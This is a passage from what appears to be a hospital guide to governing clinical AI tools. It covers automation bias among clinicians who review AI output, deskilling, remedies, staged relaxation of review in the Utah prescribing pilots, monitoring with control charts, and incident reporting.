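Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the wrongly labelled cases wrong, so a hospital can't rely on seniority as its only safeguard. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in a clinic, because nearly a third of the test suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient depended on the answers.

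Reviewers can also miss what the AI failed to mark. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The study was small and used an unusually high share of AI errors. Still, it suggests that nurses who use a sepsis alert system may watch unflagged patients less closely than they did without it.

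Drafted messages have produced similar results. In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and that only one doctor dealt with all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors:

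- a misspelled medicine name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

Only five doctors noticed the problem in the last draft. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use, so a hospital can't judge the quality of its reviews by asking the reviewers. Every doctor worked from drafts, so the simulation doesn't show how many of these problems, such as ketoacidosis in a parent's message, they would have missed when writing their own replies.

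*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases in 75 minutes in the summer of 2025. All could choose to consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. They also put the correct diagnosis first less often (76.1% against 90.5%).

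The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases, but only three had faulty advice. If the errors didn't affect the other three, the doctors lost an average of about 28 points on the cases with faulty advice. Participants didn't have to use the advice, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. The trial had no untrained doctors to compare them with, so the course may have helped somewhat, but they still missed errors. In 2026 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that highly recommends training before doctors use AI in the medical record, as Henry reports. The training is sensible, but a hospital should still expect trained staff to miss errors.

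People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. How hard the advice is to check does seem to matter. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check, and that junior staff and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often.

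Reviewing drafted notes can work much better than these experiments suggest. According to *For the record*, a review of AI documentation, human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes from speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. Many such errors are easy to see because a misheard word often makes no sense, but a fluent sentence about an examination that never took place is harder to notice.

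### When AI support improves results

A Swedish trial shows that clinicians with AI can do better than clinicians without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results for about 106,000 women. Researchers randomly assigned them to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round.

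| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which Sánchez summarises. Sensitivity with AI is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%, when both kinds of cancer are counted. Most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would have risen to 78%. The difference in interval cancers, 82 against 93, could be due to chance.

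Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women who had them, and the trial did not measure how many, or deaths from breast cancer. But women screened with AI had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), which is encouraging.

The AI marked suspicious areas on mammograms. It also sent high-risk examinations to two radiologists and the rest to one, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* puts the reduction in reading work at 44%. A hospital could review AI-drafted messages in a similar way. A nurse and a doctor might both read replies about chest pain or blood thinners, while one person reads replies about appointments.

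These results are compatible with the 2023 experiment, in which the least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, they would rate 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 20 = 77% of cases correctly overall. That looks acceptable, but they would still misrate four in five of the cases the AI got wrong. The Swedish trial measured the overall results of radiologists working with AI, so it can't show how often they corrected it.

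### When the model alone does better than the doctor

In other studies, doctors added little to the AI's performance or did worse than the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations.

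Newer models have since done well on harder tests. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) mentions a Harvard-led study in which OpenAI's o1-preview matched or surpassed doctors at emergency-room triage, choosing tests and managing cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's AI on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The AI found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%).

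If a tool is usually right, reviewers can make the final result worse by changing correct outputs. Suppose a tool gives the right answer in 90 of 100 cases. A doctor corrects six of the ten wrong answers but also changes nine of the right ones:

90 + 6 − 9 = 87 correct answers

The review has reduced the total number of right answers. To increase it, the doctor would have to change fewer than six of the 90 right answers to wrong ones, or less than 7%. As tools improve, reviewers have fewer errors to correct, while the number of right answers they could mistakenly change grows.

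This doesn't mean hospitals should drop the review. The six corrections might include one for a child with ketoacidosis, while the errors in the nine spoiled answers might be minor. Written cases also favour the model, because somebody has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to write down. When the clinician and the tool disagree, the clinician should look for a fact that would settle the question, such as the result of a repeat lactate test, rather than automatically prefer either answer.

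Better ways of combining doctors and models may also exist. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance, and other work that suggests larger gains when doctors also get AI training.

### What clinicians do with drafts in practice

In early live use, clinicians often ignored AI-drafted replies to patient messages or rewrote most of the text. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians used 12% of drafts in one health system and 20% in another. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians at a Dutch hospital started from the draft for 529 of 919 messages, but kept more than a tenth of its text in only 227.

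*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of drafted replies and found that nearly all drafts in live use needed editing.

Heavily editing AI-drafted replies to patients partly protects against over-reliance, though a doctor can rewrite the greeting and leave a wrong dose unchanged. Editing also reduces the time the drafts save. According to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, researchers at New York University measured a saving of about 20 seconds per reply, or 7%, and warned that reviewing and editing might cancel it out. In a trial that Hu and colleagues describe, doctors given drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer messages.

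Doctors rewrite AI drafts partly because the drafts often lack clinical context. Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI replies with real ones from 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors. "We find that AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one," one of them said in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026). As models improve and have access to more of the chart, doctors will probably edit less. Errors should also become rarer, which will give reviewers less practice at finding them.

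### Why a larger volume can defeat the review

In one of the studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts to 100 invented cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death if sent unedited. For a hypothetical clinic, suppose that 5% of drafts contain a harmful error. Among 1,000 drafts, 50 would be harmful. If doctors catch 60% of those, 20 reach patients:

50 × (1 − 0.60) = 20

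The clinic is pleased with the tool and doubles its use to 2,000 drafts, without adding any time for review. The doctors read faster and now catch only 40% of the errors:

100 × (1 − 0.40) = 60

Doubling the number of drafts tripled the number of harmful messages, from 20 to 60. To keep the number at 20, the doctors would have had to catch 80% of the harmful drafts. If they caught only 40%, no more than 1.7% of the tool's drafts could have been harmful.

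No single doctor would notice this change. Each of the 20 doctors, reviewing 100 drafts, would send three harmful messages instead of one and might never hear about any of them. The governance lead therefore has to track the number of drafts per reviewer and use monitoring audits to estimate the detection rate. If the true rate is closer to the one-third in Biro's simulation, 33 of the original 50 harmful drafts would already be being sent.

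### Loss of skill

A clinician who relies on a tool may become worse at working without it. This matters during an outage, and it also weakens the clinician's review of the tool's output, since a doctor has to be able to recognise sepsis to see that a sepsis alert is wrong.

The main evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting polyps in colonoscopy. Each endoscopist had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at procedures done without AI, 795 in the three months before the introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez gives the fall a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

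The study compared two periods, so something other than AI may have caused the change. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* dates the study to September 2021 through March 2022, so the "before" patients came mostly in autumn and the "after" patients mostly in winter. The two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss lasts.

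The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall was larger at centres that started with higher detection rates. They took this as a sign that even skilled doctors are susceptible. But unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway, so the same pattern could arise by chance.

Budzyń and colleagues also asked whether earlier trials had overstated the benefit of AI, because doctors who had already used it might do worse in the comparison group, where they worked without it. The American College of Gastroenterology (2025) considers this suggestion hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each comparison group had used AI before.

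Later evidence is mixed. Researchers at one Japanese centre followed its endoscopists from 2021 to 2023 and found no sign of deskilling. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that AI raised detection among endoscopists of every skill level across more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' facilities. That study concerns performance with AI, so it does not rule out a loss of unaided skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* describes the evidence on long-term effects as scarce and notes that some studies of routine practice cast doubt on whether AI raises detection at all.

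Even if the Polish result is correct, AI may still help patients overall. Suppose a centre finds adenomas in 28% of colonoscopies before it has AI. Afterwards it finds them in 36% with AI but only 22% without it. If it uses AI in a share *p* of colonoscopies, its overall rate will match the old one when:

36*p* + 22(1 − *p*) = 28, so *p* = 6/14 ≈ 43%

A centre that uses AI in nearly every procedure would do much better than before, while one that has it in only one room out of four would do worse. If a tool is switched on for only some of a doctor's patients, the hospital should therefore check how the others fare.

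Opinions differ on how much unaided skill doctors will need. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at MetroHealth, told Tanner that he once worried that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he said, they can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. That argument works when the technology can replace the old skill, but a sepsis alert that misses four in ten cases cannot yet replace a doctor's own ability to recognize sepsis.

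Trainees are at greater risk because they may never acquire the skill. The nearest experimental evidence comes from software engineering. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 engineers did a coding task. Those who had an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz about the task afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. They did especially badly on questions about finding errors, which clinicians also have to do when they review AI output.

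Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers on the Polish study, told Lenharo that deskilling has no established solution. Practice without AI, which Cao and colleagues recommend for simulation training, is the obvious thing to try. But if the tool works, practising without it on real patients means some of them will get a less sensitive examination. Endoscopists can practise on recorded videos instead, and trainees can write their own assessment of a patient before they see the tool's.

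### Which remedies work and what they cost

Clinicians can form their own view before they see the AI's. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish screening study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high enough AI risk score sent the case to a consensus discussion even when neither radiologist had picked it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this triple reading was superior to conventional reading. The radiologists could not copy the AI's errors in their first reading, but the hospital still needed two readers for every case and so gave up the 44% saving.

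Forming a view first may also make a doctor more likely to reject a correct suggestion, one of the problems Goh and colleagues suspected. This approach suits decisions where a mistake would be serious and the clinician can check a disagreement quickly. It is hard to apply to a sepsis alert because the nurse already knows the alert has gone off, but she can at least examine the patient before reading the score and the reasons for it.

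**Explanations and sources.** Sánchez warns that explanations generated after a prediction may not reflect how the model reached it, and may increase trust without helping clinicians tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. But *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that when a language model explained its reasoning, doctors were better at identifying and correcting its errors in written radiology cases. Whether an explanation helps may depend on whether the user can check it. For example, "High risk because of lactate" is easy to check if the screen shows the lactate value and the time of the blood draw.

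Checking is quicker still when each sentence of a drafted note links to the matching moment in the recording. Invented statements stand out because they have no source, but the links don't reveal what the draft leaves out. The software could help catch omissions by listing the medicines and symptoms that are in the recording but missing from the draft, though that list would need checking too.

**A warning about doubtful advice.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this remedy in a randomised trial. Seventy-two doctors with AI training received six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and accuracy rating for the advice, based on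 ratings from three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The improvement is about half of the 14 points that doctors lost to faulty advice in the 2025 trial, although the two trials used different models and can't be compared exactly. The doctors saw both cues together, so it isn't clear which one helped. A hospital would have to pay for three more models and test whether they detect its own tool's errors. If a wrong draft gets a green light, the doctor could check it less carefully than if there were no light.

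Sánchez passes on a recommendation that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an AI's advice, with a reason other than that the AI gave it. These records would make disagreements with the AI visible and could matter if a patient later brings a claim. Sánchez cites no trial of their effect on errors. If the software asks for a reason only when the user rejects an output, accepting becomes quicker, which may increase automation bias. If it asks every time, staff will soon type "agree" instead of giving a real reason. It is better to require a reason only for a few high-risk decisions, whether the clinician accepts or rejects the advice.

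*For the record* found that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each drafted note. At that rate, a doctor who has 20 visits a day and one note per visit might need 90 minutes of protected time for editing. Editing times may differ in practice, so a hospital should measure its own.

| Task | Time per note | Time per day | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the key points before reading the draft | 20 seconds | 7 minutes | Details the doctor has forgotten |
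| Check medicines and allergies against their sources | 45 seconds | 15 minutes | Errors elsewhere in the note |
| Write a reason for every decision | 15 seconds | 5 minutes | Most errors, if the reasons become routine |
| Edit the whole draft | 4.5 minutes | 90 minutes | Omissions |

There is little direct evidence that protected time helps clinicians catch errors, but the other remedies depend on clinicians having that time. A doctor with an hour of notes left at 7 p.m. will skip the list of key points and ignore the links. The clinical owner should time the review during the pilot and schedule that much time for it. If a drafted reply saves 20 seconds of writing but takes 40 seconds to check properly, the clinic should decide whether the drafts are worth having for other reasons, such as a kinder tone.

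A reasonable start for the drafting tool is to link medicines and allergies to their sources in every note, cap the number of drafts per session, and have doctors list the key points for complicated visits. If doctors can't keep up, the governance lead should first switch off drafts for the messages where an error could do most harm, because doctors who write those replies themselves must at least read the patient's message.

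## Going live, monitoring performance and reporting incidents

Even careful reviewers miss some errors, and no single nurse or doctor sees enough cases to notice a pattern. Before a tool goes live across the hospital, the governance lead has to decide how staff will measure its results, which results would mean they stop using it, and how people will report what goes wrong.

### The launch decision

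For a high-tier tool, the full committee makes the launch decision. By now it should have the local test results, the pilot report and an acceptable contract. The launch record can fit on one page and should state:

- the evidence, including what nobody has tested yet;
- the clinical and technical owners and their deputies, who have agreed to the job;
- what staff do when the tool is down;
- the results that would make the hospital investigate, restrict or stop the tool.

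The fallback of returning to manual screening needs its own test, because it will fail if the paper forms have gone or half the nurses joined after the ward stopped using them. The technical owner can switch the alert off on the pilot ward for one announced shift while the clinical owner counts how many patients the nurses screen on time. Staff must also be able to tell when the tool is down. The sepsis alert is silent both when every patient is well and when the data feed has failed, so the screen should show when the tool last ran.

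As with the pass marks for local testing, the committee should write down the stopping thresholds in advance. These figures are illustrative.

| Signal | Investigate | Restrict or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts that chart reviewers confirm | Below 16% in one week | Below 16% two weeks running, with no explanation |
| Vital signs reaching the model | More than 5% arrive over an hour late | None arrive for 30 minutes |
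| Alerts that nobody opens within 30 minutes | 10% in a week | 25% in a week |
| Severe errors in a monthly audit of 200 drafts | One | Three |
| Output shown for the wrong patient | Any report | One confirmed case |

One confirmed wrong-patient case is enough reason to stop using the tool, because the same fault could affect any patient and a plausible note about somebody else is hard to spot.

### Loosening the review in stages

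A hospital can start by having a person approve every output, then relax the review as evidence builds up. Utah is testing this approach in a pilot that began in October 2026. An AI from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after the AI issues them for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

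The pilot lasts 12 months. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company must have an effective plan to monitor and minimise risks, and it can't change its safety protocol without every party's signature. The agreement also states that Utah does not endorse the technology.

As with a sample of drafts, finding no errors in *n* patients is still consistent with a true error rate of about 3/*n* (the "rule of three"), or 3% for 100 patients. At that rate, there would be about a 5% chance of finding no errors.

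| Patients reviewed, with no errors | The true error rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits hold only if the physician notices every error. If physicians catch only a third of them, as in the simulation with faulty message drafts, the limits triple, to about 9% after 100 patients and 1.8% after 500. That may be tolerable for acne creams, where most mistakes would probably irritate the skin. For blood thinners, even 0.6% would mean 60 wrong prescriptions in every 10,000.

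The weekly sample can also miss many errors. If 2% of prescriptions are wrong, a random sample of 20 has a 33% chance of containing at least one error, while a sample of 100 has an 87% chance. Reviewers are more likely to find errors if they also read the cases most likely to be wrong, such as those where the patient complained of side effects or sent a blurred photograph.

An earlier Utah pilot, with Doctronic, covers prescription renewals. A physician must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and about 10% of later ones at random, according to the law firm Dinsmore's summary, *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting by drug class is sensible because the AI could renew 250 blood pressure prescriptions correctly and still make mistakes with antidepressants.

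The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds an intermediate stage in which a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it. Reviewers score the risk of any disagreement between the AI and the physician. In a simple agreement rate, a disagreement over whether to supply 30 or 90 days of medication would count the same as a missed drug interaction.

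The department wrote that letter because 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board had urged it to suspend the pilot immediately. The department refused, saying a physician was still approving every renewal. This is a fair answer for the first stage, but the board was worried about the AI renewing prescriptions without enough clinical oversight, which becomes possible only later.

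The two sides also disagree about how hard the task is. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the renewals as routine and based on guidelines. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objects that a renewal often needs individual judgement, for instance about overdue laboratory tests or new side effects. The first stage can help settle this if the physicians look for those problems themselves and don't just check that the AI followed its guideline.

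Neither later review nor sampling would count as clinician review under the draft law that Utah's AI office posted in November. A hospital that copies the stages should therefore treat the later stages as human-on-the-loop oversight, and reserve them for tasks where a mistake does little harm before someone finds it. The hospital should also write down what would move a tool back a stage, such as one severe error.

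### Tools that act

Most academic medical centres designed their governance for AI that gives advice, according to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a handbook chapter. Such governance does not settle what a tool may do when it sends a message, updates a medicine list and requests an insurer's approval in one run.

In October 2026, the AMA released a framework for AI agents in healthcare. Its main principle, according to *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026), is that an agent needs supporting evidence before it performs clinical functions and must keep performing well. Its four questions cover which tasks a tool may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. Vaidya explains that a wrong decision early in a chain of steps could seriously harm a patient before a clinician can intervene.

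Liu and Liu propose two documents that would help a hospital answer these questions. An "automation scope of practice" records what the tool may do and under what conditions, much as a hospital records which procedures a surgeon may perform. An "autonomy safety case" links that authority to local evidence and the remaining risks. If the conditions are not met, the hospital withholds the action, downgrades the tool or suspends it.

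Suppose a sepsis tool is allowed to order a lactate test without approval. If a patient's latest vital signs are missing, the tool withholds the order and pages the nurse. If too few of its alerts prove correct, the clinical owner downgrades it to preparing orders for a doctor to approve. If it orders a test for the wrong patient, the technical owner suspends it. Liu and Liu still want independent researchers to test whether hospitals can carry out these steps and whether doing so affects care.

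### What to track and who reads it

| Measure | Example for the sepsis alert | Who reads it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | Patients with no vital signs in the past four hours | Technical owner | Daily, with automatic warnings |
| Output rate | Alerts per 100 inpatients on each ward | Technical owner | Daily |
| Accuracy | Confirmed alerts, and sepsis cases with no alert | Chief quality officer | Weekly for alerts, monthly for missed cases |
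| Subgroups | Cases found and missed by age, sex, ethnic group and ward | Chief quality officer and a domain expert | Quarterly |
| Overrides | Dismissed alerts, and what happened to those patients | Clinical owner | Monthly |
| Workload | Minutes per alert, and interrupted medicine rounds | Chief nursing officer | Monthly |
| Patient outcomes | Time to antibiotics, transfers to intensive care, deaths | Clinical owner and governance lead | Quarterly |

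Faults in the input data can show up within minutes, but it may take a year to tell a change in deaths from chance. If a ward's new monitors stop sending respiratory rates, the technical owner should find out from the checks in the first row of the table, long before those in the last row could detect the problem. A low-tier tool may need only the checks in the first two rows. The AMA's *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* likewise calls for governance in proportion to a system's intended use and potential harm.

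Missed cases take the most effort to find. Each month, the analyst can list patients whom doctors treated for sepsis or moved to intensive care without an earlier alert, and a clinician can read their charts. El Arab and colleagues describe a monitoring programme in which consultants gave cases a second reading and staff tracked patients who came back. A hospital could use the same methods to find patients whom an AI tool had wrongly cleared.

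### When overrides and outcomes mislead

A low override rate may mean that clinicians have good reason to trust the tool, or that they have stopped reading its output. A higher rate isn't necessarily reassuring either. Two clinics can reject the same share of drafts with very different results for patients.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Drafts with a harmful error | 50 | 50 |
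| Harmful drafts rejected | 28 | 2 |
| Sound drafts rejected | 2 | 28 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Harmful drafts sent | 22 | 48 |

To tell the clinics apart, someone has to audit drafts that the doctors accepted. The audit can also show that an override rate is too low. If 5% of drafts contain a harmful error and doctors reject only 1% of all drafts, they are accepting at least four in five of the harmful ones. A very short review time also suggests that a doctor isn't checking properly, since nobody can check a page of medicines in six seconds.

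Patient outcomes can also be a misleading measure of an alert's accuracy, because a successful alert changes them. Suppose a hospital counts an alert as correct if the patient later needs intensive care. Of 100 patients with an alert, 30 would have needed intensive care without early treatment. Nurses and doctors respond quickly and prevent 15 of those transfers, which lowers the alert's measured accuracy from 30% to 15%.

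El Arab and colleagues report a study which found that this feedback loop could make successful models appear to get worse. If a developer then "corrects" the model by retraining it on these records, it will learn that 15 very sick patients were safe to ignore. The study also showed that monitoring which accounts for the feedback loop could avoid harmful retraining.

The opposite error also occurs, for example when an alert prompts an antibiotic order that then helps classify the patient as septic. Chart reviewers can reduce both problems by judging what condition the patient was in when the alert fired. A hospital that launches the alert ward by ward, in random order, can also compare outcomes between wards that have the alert and wards still waiting for it.

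### A control chart for the sepsis alert

The share of correct alerts will vary from week to week even if nothing is wrong. A control chart plots the weekly figure against limits that chance alone would rarely cross. Suppose the alert goes off 100 times a week, and in the first months reviewers confirm 30% of alerts. The standard deviation of the weekly share is:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points

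The usual limits are three standard deviations either side of the average:

30% − 3 × 4.6% ≈ 16%

30% + 3 × 4.6% ≈ 44%

A week with 20 confirmed alerts is within the limits, and a week with 16 is just below the lower limit, which is 16.3% before rounding. If the true rate is still 30%, a week will fall below that limit only about once in 1,000 weeks, so the hospital should take such a week seriously. A hospital that runs 30 such charts for different wards and tools should still expect a false alarm about every eight months.

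A limit that gives few false alarms is slow to detect smaller changes. If the true rate drops to 20%, each week has only a 19% chance of falling below the limit, so the hospital will wait about five weeks on average for a signal. Many control charts therefore have a second rule, such as investigating after eight weeks in a row below the average. Any given eight weeks would all fall below the average by chance alone only about once in 500 times.

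A single ward usually has too few alerts for a weekly chart. With 10 alerts a week, the lower limit would be below zero, so even a week with no correct alerts would not cross it. At a 30% confirmed rate, the limit is above zero only when there are more than 21 alerts. A small ward should therefore plot monthly results instead.

The hospital also needs a chart of the number of alerts. If a fault cuts them from 100 a week to 40, and reviewers confirm 18 of those, the confirmed rate rises from 30% to 45%. That is within the wider limits for 40 alerts and looks like an improvement, but the alert now finds 18 patients a week instead of 30. On a chart of weekly counts, the limits around 100 are about 70 and 130, so a drop to 40 would be clearly outside them.

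### When a week falls below the limit

| Role | On the first day | Within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Technical owner | Looks for missing inputs, changed units or an unannounced update, and switches the alert off if data are missing | Repairs any fault and recalculates the week's scores |
| Chief quality officer | Checks the count and has a second clinician reread 20 charts | Decides whether to suspend the alert |
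| Clinical owner | Reads the false alerts for a common cause | Restricts the alert to wards where it still works |
| Nurses | Keep assessing every patient who sets off an alert | Tell the clinical owner what has changed on the ward |
| Governance lead | Records the signal and tells the committee | Confirms the decision and checks that ward staff know about it |

Suppose reviewers confirm only 14 of 100 alerts. The technical owner finds no fault. The clinical owner reads the 86 false alerts and sees that 31 came from one surgical ward, where patients in pain after an operation had a fast pulse. Without those 31, reviewers confirmed 14 of 69 alerts, or 20%, which is above the 13% lower limit for 69 alerts.

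The clinical owner could reasonably switch the alert off for patients in their first day after surgery and have nurses screen them by hand. But removing the worst ward after seeing the results will always make the rest look better. The remaining wards are also at 20%, well below their usual 30%, so the chief quality officer should keep the investigation open.

### An assistant built into the health record

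*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed accounts of monitoring a live tool, and it comes from the tool's vendor, Canvas Medical. It describes Hyperscribe, which the company built into its own electronic health record. Hyperscribe listens to a visit and turns the conversation into structured changes to the chart, such as a new diagnosis or a medicine order. The company tracked clinicians' feedback, scores on a fixed set of test cases, technical measures and costs. Each change to the software had to pass the test cases before release.

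To build the test, 20 clinicians wrote 1,646 scoring rubrics, two for each of 823 cases. Of the cases, 736 came from real visits by 168 patients, and a language model generated the other 87. The team ran seven versions of Hyperscribe on every case. The first four had median scores of 83% to 84%, despite changes to the instructions and the structure of the software. The last three scored 94% to 95%, after the team switched to newer versions of the underlying language models. Shah and colleagues conclude that the better models probably improved quality more than their own redesigns did.

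Even in the last three versions, a quarter of notes scored about 80% or less, which the median does not show. Clinicians also found treatment plans, including medication changes and follow-up, hard to capture in a rubric, though errors there could matter most.

Clinicians using Hyperscribe with real patients sent in 107 comments between September and December 2025. Error reports fell from 79% of the comments in September to 30% in December, while praise rose from 14% to 45%. Some of the improvement seems real. In one patient's note, the tool had recorded her father's psychiatric problems as hers. The team traced this error to vague instructions about who was speaking. They rewrote the instructions and changed the speech-recognition supplier, and such complaints became rare.

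These percentages could be based on very few comments, since 11 errors among 14 comments in September and six among 20 in December would give the same figures. The comments came from early adopters, and unhappy users may have stopped commenting. Shah and colleagues recognise that silence can mean disengagement, but point out that comments kept coming and increasingly asked for new features.

The two main measures also picked up different problems. Users complained that they couldn't stop a recording once they had paused it, which scoring the finished notes would not reveal. During the experiments, 6.6% of attempts to generate a note met at least one error, but automatic retries brought the completion rate to 99.6%. A hospital that sees only the completion rate could miss a rise in errors.

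Canvas Medical's study of its own product shows that a team can trace a clinician's complaint to a particular step in the software and fix the problem within one release. The team needed logs of every step to do this, and a hospital should ask for such logs when it buys a similar tool. The study covered only one vendor and did not measure whether patients did better.

### What studies of monitoring have found

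The 18 studies that El Arab and colleagues reviewed in July 2026 support monitoring several measures. In one study, a model's calibration got worse while its ability to rank patients stayed fairly stable, so a hospital that tracked only the area under the curve would have noticed little. In another, patients' data changed in clinically important ways while overall performance changed little. A third linked an imaging tool's false positives to the make of scanner and image faults, and recorded a probable case of automation bias.

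The review also describes a team that tracked user comments and how often its software was used, failed technically or received the wrong images. The team used the results to change the rules for routing images, repair faults and replace a model. Another team monitored a model that predicts blood culture results and found that its performance stayed stable as the clinical setting changed.

But only a few of the 18 studies monitored tools in live use. Most of that evidence came from radiology and wealthy countries, and none of the studies was a prospective trial of an intervention. So nobody has shown that one way of monitoring protects patients better than another. El Arab and colleagues searched only English-language journal articles, so they may have missed internal reports from hospitals and vendors. The main reason to use the measures above is that each would have caught known failures.

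### Reporting incidents

Staff should report an AI incident even if nobody was hurt. Examples include a draft with another patient's history, a septic patient who triggered no alert, a wrong dose that the doctor corrected, and a workaround that nurses have invented. They don't need to report every false sepsis alert, because the chart already records them.

An urgent fault needs a phone call to the on-call person who can switch the tool off. Everything else can go through the hospital's existing incident system, with a box to tick if AI was involved. A separate AI form would probably collect fewer reports, since a nurse may not know whether the software or a colleague caused the problem. The person reporting needs to record only the patient, the time, what the tool produced and what the user did. The technical owner adds the software version and input data, and saves the logs and any recording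 before the routine deletion date.

The patient safety manager then decides who else to notify. US hospitals must report to the Food and Drug Administration and the manufacturer within 10 working days if a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death. They normally report serious injuries to the manufacturer. Many drafting tools are not regulated as medical devices, so the contract should set deadlines for the vendor to investigate a report and warn its other customers.

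People stop reporting if they never hear what happened. The safety manager could acknowledge each report within one working day and send a result or a progress note within two weeks. The six outcomes that Shah and colleagues used are a good basis for the reply:

- the team has fixed the fault;
- the team needs more information from the reporter;
- the tool worked as designed, and the reporter expected something else;
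- the tool would need a new feature;
- the tool needs different settings for this clinic;
- the cause is unclear, and the investigation continues.

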